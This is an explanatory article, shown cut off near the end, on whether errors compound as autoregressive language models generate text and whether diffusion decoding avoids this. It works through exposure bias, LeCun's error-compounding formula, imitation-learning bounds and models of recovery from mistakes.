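# Sampling drift in autoregressive language models: whether errors build up as text is generated, and whether diffusion decoding avoids it

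## How language models generate text, and what drift means

Sampling drift is a decline in the quality or typicality of a language model's text as the text gets longer, caused by the model's reliance on its own earlier output. Most language models write one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on the pieces already written. If an early piece is slightly wrong, the model has to continue from text that contains the error. Critics argue that these errors build up, but other researchers have looked for the build-up and found little of it. Some researchers build diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps, partly in the hope of avoiding the problem.

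This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to writers using "error accumulation" to mean several different things. A little mathematics helps distinguish these meanings.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most language models today work this way, as *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), an essay on one of the alternatives, notes.

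The probability of a whole sequence of T tokens is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat". It then gives "The cat sat" a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.0001.

This factorisation is exact because any distribution over documents can be factored this way. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) points out that, with unlimited computation, getting better at predicting the next token is therefore the same as getting better at modelling whole documents. When computation is limited, the order of writing can matter. For example, a program can easily produce a true sentence of the form "The prime factors of N are…" by picking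 the primes first and multiplying them to get N, but a model that writes from left to right has to commit to N and then factor it.

*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes the loop a program runs to generate text. The program starts with a special opening symbol, then repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the context, until the model produces an end marker. The program never changes a token after appending it.

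During training, by contrast, the model predicts each token of a human-written text from the human-written tokens before it. Even if it would have guessed a token wrongly, it is given the real one when predicting the next. This is called teacher forcing, after a teacher who marks each part of an exam question and then gives the pupil the right answer to use in the next part. It lets a transformer, the standard architecture, train on every position of a text at once. As Schmidt argues, it also needs no special justification, because it follows directly from the factorisation when the goal is to make real text as probable as possible.

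The model therefore trains on text that people wrote but generates from text that it wrote itself. During training, it may give "Sydney" some probability after "The capital of Australia is", but it predicts the words that follow from a context containing "Canberra". If it samples "Sydney" during generation, it predicts the rest of the paragraph with "Sydney" in the context.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described this discrepancy for systems that caption images, parse sentences and recognise speech. A few months later Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named it exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions. Both papers also warned that errors would quickly accumulate as a result. *Beyond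 Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) criticises the literature's tendency to mention exposure bias and error propagation together. Exposure bias is the discrepancy itself, and error propagation is the accumulation of errors it might cause, so a model can have exposure bias without any drift.

### Log loss, entropy and divergence

Write p for the true distribution of human text and q for the distribution a model has learned. The model's log loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to real tokens in real contexts:

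$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position t. If the model gives the real next token a probability of 0.05, the log loss for that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) connect perplexity to the number of plausible next words, with a perplexity of 20 corresponding roughly to 20 equally likely options.

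Entropy per step has almost the same formula. The difference is whose text goes in. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, define it at step t as

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

with the text now drawn from the model. It measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the next token of something it is writing itself.

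Researchers compare a model's entropy, or average uncertainty, with its log loss because the two should agree on text like its training data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the two are equal on the training data once training has converged, and find that they match closely for a family of open models called OLMo 2. If a model's entropy on its own text rises well above its log loss on human text, the most obvious possible cause is the change from human-written to model-written context.

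The remaining quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a single next-token choice,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{j} p(j) \log \frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$$

where j runs over the vocabulary. If the true odds between two tokens are 90 to 10 and the model's are 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.037 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Log loss is the sum of this divergence and the entropy of human text itself, so even a perfect model has a log loss above zero: people are not fully predictable.

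KL divergence has a chain rule, which carries it from single tokens to whole sequences:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{1:T}) \,\|\, q(x_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Zucchet and Linderman give the short proof. Both sequence probabilities are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over real text turns each term into the divergence between two next-token distributions, because term t does not depend on later tokens. The contexts in the sum are all real, because they come from p, the first of the two distributions.

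### Why a growing total is not drift

Imagine a model whose divergence from human text is 0.02 nats at every position, forever. No token is any worse than the one before. The total still grows in proportion to length:

| Tokens | Divergence per token (nats) | Total divergence (nats) | How many times likelier a typical human passage is under the true distribution than under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
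| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | about 485 million |

The last column looks alarming only because it is the exponential of the one before it. Any fixed difference between two distributions becomes easy to detect with enough data, just as a slightly loaded die becomes easy to identify after enough throws, though its bias stays the same.

In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself whose stored record of the context they had compressed to save memory. The two differed by about 0.023 nats per token, and the total difference reached about 6 nats after 250 tokens. At that point the compressed copy gave a typical passage from the original roughly a four-hundredth of the probability that the original gave it. Yao and colleagues call this compounding, but the measured total rises in roughly a straight line, as it would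 if the difference per token stayed constant. The contexts in the calculation also all come from the uncompressed model, so the calculation cannot show what happens when the compressed copy continues from its own mistakes.

Detecting drift requires a second measurement, on contexts the model wrote. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, sums the per-token divergence over real contexts and again over the small model's own, and treats the difference as the damage from error propagation. But the sums can differ without drift in the strict sense, which requires the per-token divergence to rise with position. If the divergence is 0.02 nats per token on real contexts and a constant 0.03 on the model's own, the sums differ by 10 nats after 1,000 tokens. The model does worse on its own text, but no worse at token 1,000 than at token 100.

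*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same distinction as a pair of bounds. If a model's average error on real contexts is ε per token, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is Tε if earlier errors don't increase later ones, and T²ε if the error per token grows in proportion to position. With ε at 0.02 and T at 1,000, the bounds are 20 and 20,000. The total error is hard to measure because the true distribution of human continuations is unknown for strange machine-written contexts, so Arora and colleagues used another language model as a stand-in for it.

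### Three claims about longer text

People who say that language models get worse with length may mean drift, a fall in the quality of each new token as the text goes on. Braverman and colleagues reported an example in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Its perplexity on real text was 23.7. When it generated text, its entropy per step rose as the text lengthened, and over long stretches the exponential of that entropy, which is comparable to perplexity, was 61.2. It was as if the number of plausible next words had risen from about 24 to about 61.

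They may instead mean that a longer text is more likely to contain at least one mistake, which is true of nearly any writer, human or machine. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error at each token, independent of what came before, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in 100 tokens and 63% in 1,000. The chance rises with length even though later tokens are no more likely to be wrong than earlier ones.

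Or they may mean that long tasks fail more often. The failure rate depends on how many steps must succeed and how much harm each error does. A job with 10 necessary steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, works about 90% of the time, and one with 100 such steps works about 37% of the time. A misplaced bracket can stop a program from running, whereas a misspelt word does little harm to an essay. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, on a set of software-repair problems, a score for overlap with the reference answer stayed above 75% of its normal level under compression, but the share of outputs that were validly formatted code changes dropped to nearly zero. A system that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bracket can still finish after making many mistakes.

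So evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. The failure rate on long tasks can rise while token quality stays steady, and a model could drift noticeably in style but still complete the task.

### Truncation

Developers rarely draw tokens from a model's raw probabilities. They use truncation, a family of rules that suppress unlikely tokens. For example, four candidate tokens might have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Temperature raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, so the last token falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. If k is 2, the first two remain, and rescaling raises them to 62.5% and 37.5%. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens, taking as few as it needs for their probabilities to add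 up to at least p, so a p of 0.9 keeps the first three.

Cao and colleagues describe these rules as improving quality but reducing diversity, which they measure by log loss on human text. People sometimes choose an unlikely word, and if top-k or top-p has removed that word, the log loss on the passage is infinite. Truncation also complicates the study of drift because it changes the contexts the model uses to generate later words.

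### Where the views divide

Researchers who expect errors to compound start from exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues argued that an early mistake can put a model in a situation it never encountered in training, which leads to further bad choices. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) also argues that tiny errors under teacher forcing add up to a deviation that grows with the length of the sequence.

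Sceptics mostly accept the mismatch but doubt that it makes errors build up. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested separately whether machine-written contexts hurt the next token and whether the harm increases as the text goes on. They found some support for the first claim and none for the second. When they gave a model shuffled or even random words as its context, it went back to producing fairly ordinary sentences, an ability they call self-recovery. Cao and Vempala prove that, for one class of network, minimising log loss can produce a model that continues a real passage for k tokens so well that no tester of limited size can reliably tell the continuation from human text. They also prove that the model size needed does not depend on the length of the document.

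Supporters of diffusion would replace left-to-right generation. A masked diffusion model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several denoising steps, keeping some of its predictions at each step. Each prediction can use tokens on both sides of the blank. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) argue in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that mistakes in left-to-right generation are permanent and spread through the rest of the output, whereas a model that refines the whole sequence can correct them.

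Much of this can be tested experimentally. The camps disagree about whether per-token quality measurably falls in long generated text, and whether larger models and further training eliminate the decline. They also disagree about whether a mistake in a long chain of reasoning makes the next one more likely or gets noticed and corrected, and whether denoising removes the mismatch or moves it elsewhere. *MemDLM* (2026) reports that a standard masked diffusion model also predicts worse from its own half-finished sequences than from real text with blanks in it, and that the gap widens towards the end of generation.

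## The view that errors compound with length

The best-known argument that autoregressive models cannot write reliably at length comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token the model writes has some probability e of taking it out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if no token does so:

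$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If e is 0.001, so that 99.9% of tokens are fine, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01% of the time. The chance of success halves about every 690 tokens. With a smaller e, it falls more slowly but still exponentially. If e is ten times smaller, the chance falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000. A 90% chance of success at 10,000 tokens would require an e of about 1 in 95,000.

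LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but in posts collected by 基素 in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem and that a solution would have to give up autoregression while keeping the models fluent. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft blog post, suggests that the leading laboratories have used more data and computing power to reduce e until the usable length (roughly 1/e tokens) exceeds what people need. If so, the formula could be correct and still have little practical importance. Miranda's evidence, which is circumstantial, is that in 2022 a person had to supervise almost every step a model took, and by 2026 long unsupervised runs were routine.

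The formula describes the growing chance of at least one mistake rather than drift, because e stays constant. LeCun blurred this distinction in an interview about a Harvard-era version of the argument, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he called the result an exponential drift. He also called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The Harvard slide does not mention this assumption, but slides from September 2025 do, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

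LeCun does not withdraw the formula in the 2026 sources cited here, but now puts more weight on objections that do not depend on it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun names three limits of language models, none of which is compounding errors: nobody can predict noisy physical data in every detail, the models have no internal model of the world to plan with, and experts cannot write training answers for the endless supply of unusual questions. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reported that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics but poorly with the physical world. The 2024 slides had listed mathematics among the things these models are not good for. One bad step can ruin a long proof or program, so success in these fields suggests that e is now very small or that models repair many of their errors.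 At the end of November, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆* (2026), LeCun was still arguing that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

### Testing the premises

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the formula's assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. Applying the formula also requires first defining what counts as an error.

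Language usually allows many right answers, such as "Canberra is the capital" and "the capital is Canberra", so a model that departs from a reference text has not necessarily made a mistake. LeCun's tree already contains every correct answer, but having many of them affects how large e is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes the difference. Any departure makes an answer wrong if it must match one reference token for token, but if answers with the same meaning count as the same, a model goes wrong only when it commits to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right answer.

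This suggests that "leaving the tree" is ambiguous. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If the tree contains only texts free of mistakes, the model has left it, but it can still write "no, Canberra" and finish with the right answer. If the tree instead contains every text that could still end well, leaving it is irreversible by definition, but writing "Sydney" doesn't leave it. The argument works only if errors are both common and permanent, which is hard to get from a single definition. The exceptions are cases where the model has no room for a correction, such as a fixed answer format, or where another program has already acted on the text.

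Independence matters less than the debate suggests. Let $e_t$ be the chance of an error at step t, given that there has been none so far. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

whether or not the errors are independent. If $e_t$ never falls below some floor ε, the chance of a correct answer is at most $(1-ε)^n$, which still shrinks exponentially. Majumdar proves a more general bound of this kind, again without independence, but assumes that later tokens never undo an error.

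The exponential decay depends on $e_t$, the chance of an error at token $t$, staying above some fixed positive minimum. A model might make fewer mistakes as the context fills up and narrows what can sensibly come next. If $e_t$ starts at 0.001 and halves every 1,000 tokens, the chance of an error-free text levels off at about 24%.

Dependence between errors does matter when estimating e from an average error rate. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 tokens, but the errors come in bunches of ten. About 90% of its 1,000-token texts will contain no errors, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

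Dependence can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors raise the chance of later ones:

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

Here $q_t$ is the chance of failure at step t, $\bar{q}$ is that chance when every earlier step is correct, and c is the strength of the carry-over. If $\bar{q}$ is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the failure rate rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 2% at step 300, which is drift in the strict sense. The paper presents the equation as an intuition and does not fit either parameter to data. This kind of feedback does not change the result of LeCun's formula, because the formula counts an answer as wrong after one mistake, however many follow.

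### Whether mistakes can be undone

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the remaining premise that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The wrong token does stay in the context, but the model can later generate text that identifies it as wrong.

A participant in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought written reasoning showed conclusively that errors do not simply accumulate. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can notice a wrong estimate and revise it, so the chance of a wrong final answer goes up and then comes down. Another participant agreed, but replied that longer texts might still take a model further from anything in its training data. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun has called written reasoning a "very, very inefficient"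 way to make prediction systems approach reasoning, but an inefficient method can still correct mistakes.

LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. The study represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results. Almost all the results in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. The models more often applied the right operation to a wrong input than made a new mistake on correct inputs, so errors did propagate.

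Even so, when the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, so a mistake in the working need not produce a wrong answer. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the products. The 82.3% figure covers only correct answers, so it doesn't give the share of mistakes that models recover from.

A simple model with two states shows how much recovery could matter. At each step the text is either sound or flawed. A sound text becomes flawed with probability e, and a flawed text becomes sound again with probability r. If $f_t$ is the chance that the text is flawed at step t, then

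$$f_{t+1} = (1-r)\,f_t + e\,(1-f_t)$$

The chance stops changing when $f_{t+1}$ equals $f_t$, which happens at

$$f = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

If e is 0.001 and r is 0.05, a flawed spell lasts 20 steps on average. Starting from a sound text, the chance that the text is flawed rises to about 1.3% at step 20 and levels off at about 2% by step 100. By step 10,000, the text almost certainly contains a mistake somewhere, but there is a 98% chance that it's sound at that step. If r is zero, the chance that the text is flawed goes to 100%, as LeCun's argument requires.

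Dziri and colleagues derive the same limit, as a minimum failure rate, and draw a pessimistic conclusion from it. They assume that recovery is much rarer than error, because recovering in their tasks means getting the right number by chance from the wrong input. If r is a tenth of e, about 91% of steps end up flawed. The same mathematics supports either side, depending on how r compares with e.

That comparison will vary with the task and with the help a model gets. Miranda proposes testing the two-state model against LeCun's formula on systems with a proof checker, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again, but the proposal includes no data. Majumdar proves that an ideal checker slows the decay, and expects checkers to work better for code than for poetry. A program can check brackets and types as the code is written, but a word's fit in a poem may depend on lines the model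 hasn't written yet.

### A model in which few tokens matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, keep LeCun's multiplication but drop the idea that every token carries the same risk. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and a remainder that grammar and the surrounding words mostly determine:

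$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

People's names and the logical turns in an argument would be key tokens, but the second "of" in a stock phrase would not. Arbuzov and colleagues expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as the context grows, so that reliability depends on k. They also propose that k grows more slowly than n, since even a book may depend on a limited number of decisions.

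The table below shows how much depends on that proposal. It takes $e_{\text{key}}$ as 0.01 and $e_{\text{non}}$ as zero, both invented for illustration.

| How many tokens are key | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 | Correct at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of them | 40% | 0.01% | practically never |
| The square root of n | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| The natural logarithm of n | 93% | 91% | 89% |
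| Always 20 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues take the 9% from earlier work, which measured that about 9% of tokens in natural text become much more predictable when a model can see distant context. But a fixed 9% belongs in the first row, where the decay is slower but still exponential. The slower-growing versions of k are a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, and that they inferred their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

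The borrowed measurement may also pick out the wrong tokens. A character's eye colour in a story can depend on distant context, but getting it wrong need not be fatal. A wrong digit in a sum can be fatal even though the model needed only the previous line to get it right.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a system that compresses its context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% of its accuracy, which they take to mean that k stays small. However, this result is about how much a model needs to read, while the formula is about how much it needs to write correctly. Their other evidence is majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. Voting raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, which they argue could not happen if errors compounded uniformly. But even with uniform compounding, the correct answer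 can win the vote if, for example, 37% of attempts are correct and the other 63% scatter over many different wrong answers.

The model is useful mainly for showing that the average error rate per token is a poor predictor of the reliability of a whole answer. It does not establish whether long answers contain so few decisive tokens, which is an empirical question.

### The version from imitation learning

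Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people will ask, but that the space of possible prompts is so large that most of it lies far from any training example, and there the model may produce nonsense. This argument does not depend on errors being independent. It is close to an older argument from robotics, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell made precise in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

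An engineer can train a car to steer by having it learn to predict what a good human driver did at each moment in a set of recordings, a method called behaviour cloning. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. The car may copy the driver almost perfectly on the recorded road, then make one small error and end up in a position it was never trained to steer from.

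Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with text. The context corresponds to the car's position, the next token to the action, and the human writer to the driver. Exposure bias corresponds to the mismatch between the positions in the recorded driving and those the car reaches when it drives itself.

Let ε be the average chance per step that the model's choice differs from the human's, measured on human-written contexts. People can continue a text in many ways, so the two sets of choices are first matched as closely as their probabilities allow. If a person would choose between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the model with 80% and 20%, the chance of a difference at that step is 0.1.

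Now imagine the person and the model writing the same text of T tokens side by side. Until their choices first differ, they have the same context, so the chance of a first difference at step t is no more than the chance of a difference there on human text. For simplicity, let that be ε at every step. If each bad token costs 1, a split at step t can cost at most 1 for that token and 1 for each token after it, or T − t + 1 in all. The regret, which is the model's expected extra cost compared with the person's, is then

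$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} ε\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{ε\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2ε$$

At the other end, suppose each difference produces one bad token and doesn't affect later ones. The regret is then Tε, or less if some of the differences do no harm. Real models fall between these extremes, depending on how long the effects of a mistake last. If a typical mistake spoils about 20 tokens, the regret is about 20Tε, which is far more than Tε but still grows in proportion to length.

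The middle columns of the table below show the expected number of flawed tokens in the two-state model when e is 0.001, with and without recovery.

| Tokens | Tε | Recovery rate of 0.05 | No recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 19 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 196 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Ross and Bagnell's version is stronger than LeCun's because it doesn't assume that errors are independent or occur at a constant rate. It allows for mistakes that can never be undone, but doesn't require them. Its result is also less dramatic, since it bounds the total loss, which grows at most with the square of the length. LeCun's formula gives the probability that a text has no errors, which can fall exponentially with length even when only a tiny share of the tokens is bad.

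The upper bound is a worst case, not a forecast. A model would come near it only if it wrote nothing acceptable after its first departure from what a person might have written. Beyond 1/ε tokens, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the length of the text. In the last row of the table, it allows for 100,000 bad tokens in a text of 10,000. The bound is this loose because ε is based only on human-written contexts, while the bound has to cover anything a model might do in other contexts. Arora and colleagues tried to measure where real models fall in this range, and other researchers have proved that under some conditions the error need not grow with length at all.

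What a model does after a mistake depends partly on whether its training text contains similar mistakes. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by normal sentences, so a model can learn to continue normally after a slip. The same participant played a game of chess against GPT-4, using a strong chess program to choose the opposing moves. GPT-4 played sensibly for about two dozen moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves in a row. Chess books rarely show a player who has forgotten where the pieces are. The participant predicted that models would have the most trouble with kinds of writing where people hide their false starts, so a long scientific paper would be harder than a long series of unedited forum posts.

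## The view that errors stay bounded

The T²ε bound gives the worst-case total error for a given error per token. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead analyzed the error after ordinary next-token training. They proved that if the model can represent the true distribution of text exactly, the error over a whole generated sequence has an upper bound that does not depend on the sequence's length.

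### From tokens to whole sequences

In next-token training, developers minimise the log loss added up over every token. Because of the factorisation, this sum depends only on the probability of the whole text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} -\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\log q(x_1, \dots, x_H)$$

where H is the horizon, the number of tokens that earlier formulas called T. Next-token training therefore selects the model that makes the training texts, taken whole, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and they already had theorems about how close it gets to the truth.

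Those theorems measure closeness by Hellinger distance. To calculate it, take the square root of each sequence's probability under the true distribution p and under the model q, square the difference, and add up the results over all possible sequences:

$$D^2(p,q) = \sum_{x} \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. It is about 0.02 for a single choice between two words when the true odds are 90 to 10 and the model's odds are 80 to 20.

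Let Π be the set of models that training could produce, and |Π| the number of them. Suppose p is one of them, which theorists call the well-specified case. After training on n independent sequences, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2(p,q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The proof bounds the chance that training selects a model far from the true distribution p. For a wrong model q, the average of $\sqrt{q(x)/p(x)}$ over sequences drawn from p is $1 - D^2/2$. Over n independent sequences, the average of the product of these ratios is $(1 - D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Training can select q only if q makes the training set at least as probable as p does, which means the product is at least 1. The chance of that is at most the product's average. Since there are |Π| models, the chance that any model at distance D or more from p meets this condition is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nD^2/2}$.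 Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the sequence length H because the proof treats each sequence as a single draw.

With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and a δ of 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so D is at most about 0.061. This limits every possible measure of quality. If r is any score between 0 and 1, then

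$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[r] - D(p,q)$$

so the model's average score is at most 6.1 percentage points below the human average. The score could be the share of good tokens among the last hundred, which would reveal drift. It could also be 1 for a text with no mistakes and 0 for any other, or 1 for a completed task. The same 6.1 points apply to texts of 100 tokens and of 100,000. People also make more mistakes in longer texts, so the model's chance of at least one mistake can still rise with length, but the gap between the model and people stays within the limit. The total number of bad tokens is not a score between 0 and 1, and the limit on that gap grows in proportion to H.

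The limit on D² stays the same at every length only under certain conditions. The training sequences have to be as long as the generated ones, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that trained on 1,000-token passages and then writes 10,000 tokens. Longer sequences also contain more text, so if a developer cuts a fixed number of tokens into passages twice as long, n halves and the limit on D² doubles. Finally, |Π| must not grow with H. A transformer meets this condition more easily than a model with separate parameters for every position, because it uses the same weights at every position.

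The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything about a real model if |Π| counts every possible setting of the parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Even with 10 trillion training tokens in passages of 1,000, the bound comes to about 2.2, which is above the maximum possible value of 2. Foster and colleagues also give a tighter version that counts nearly identical models only once, but the theorem is still more useful for showing how error depends on length than for predicting its size.

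### Why the quadratic bound is still true

Ross and Bagnell's bound is T²ε, where T is the sequence length and ε is the average rate at which a learner's choices differ from the human's. A learner trained on n sequences can reduce ε to about log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies it can choose from, so the bound becomes about T² log|Π|/n.

Foster and colleagues point out that neither step of this argument can be improved in general. However, the two steps have different worst cases. Suppose there are 1,000 training passages of 1,000 tokens each, and a model differs from the human at 0.1% of tokens. The differences might all fall in one kind of passage, which makes up a thousandth of the text and which the model gets wrong throughout. There is a 37% chance that the training set contains no such passage, so training could easily miss the problem, but 99.9% of the passages the model generates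 would be fine. If the differences were instead scattered, with about one per passage, most generated passages would go wrong somewhere. But the model would also differ from most of the training passages, so a learner would choose a perfect model instead if one were available.

The relevant measure for a whole passage is therefore the chance that it contains any departure. If the human always makes the same choice in the same context, this chance is the same whether the human or the model is writing, because their texts are identical up to the first departure. A low rate on human text then carries over to generated text without an extra factor of H. People choose words with some randomness, so for ordinary writing Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance instead.

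One bound holds the error per token at ε as texts get longer, so the total can grow with T². The other holds the error per sequence fixed, which requires the error per token to shrink as texts get longer. Log loss suits the second case because training sums it over the sequence. A model whose loss is 1 nat per sequence above the best possible is 0.001 nats per token above it at 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 at 10,000. If the gap per token stayed at 0.001, the error over the sequence could grow with length again.

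Quadratic growth also requires mistakes to keep harming later tokens. Majumdar models this by assuming that a past mistake harms a later token in proportion to how strongly that token depends on it. Suppose 1% of tokens are flawed. If each token depends equally on the 50 tokens before it, it depends on an average of 0.5 flawed tokens, however long the text gets. If it depends equally on everything before it, it depends on about 10 flawed tokens by position 1,000, and the number keeps rising. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence and poetry as an example of long-range dependence. But code can have long-range dependence too, since a wrongly defined function can break a call thousands of tokens later.

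Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, so that a perfect imitation was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with length, and in the game it shrank slightly. They also trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets, closing each one in the right order, and here the gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated expert, which is harder to learn, and a rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights also rose with length. That explanation is plausible, but the test closest to language still showed the clearest growth, even though a perfect imitation was possible.

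### When no available model is right

The well-specified case is a strong assumption for language. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied misspecification, where no model in the class matches the true distribution. This could happen when a network is too small to represent all the text on the internet, or when a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They constructed cases in which

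$$\min_{q \in \Pi} D^2(p,q) \le ε^2 \quad \text{but} \quad D^2(p,\hat q) \ge c\,\min(1,\,ε^2H)$$

where $\hat q$ is the model that next-token training returns and c is a constant. Here ε² is a squared distance between distributions over whole sequences, not an error rate per token.

If ε² is 0.001 and H is 1,000, the best model's average score on any measure is within about 3.2 percentage points of the human average. But ε²H is 1, so the trained model's squared distance can be of order 1, which is too large to guarantee much about quality.

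A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose every answer is 1,000 tokens long and each token is either a or b. The right answer is all b's for rare prompts, which make up one in 2,000, and all a's for ordinary prompts. The class contains only two models. Model A is always right on ordinary prompts but picks a or b with equal probability for every token on rare ones. Model B is always right on rare prompts but gets the first token wrong 20% of the time on ordinary ones.

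Nearly any user would prefer A, which answers 0.05% of prompts incorrectly, to B, which answers 20% incorrectly. A's squared distance from the truth is 0.001, and B's is 0.21. But on a rare prompt A loses 0.69 nats on each of the 1,000 tokens, for a total of 693 nats. Averaged over all prompts, A's loss is 0.35 nats per answer and B's is 0.22, so next-token training selects B, and more data would only make that choice more certain.

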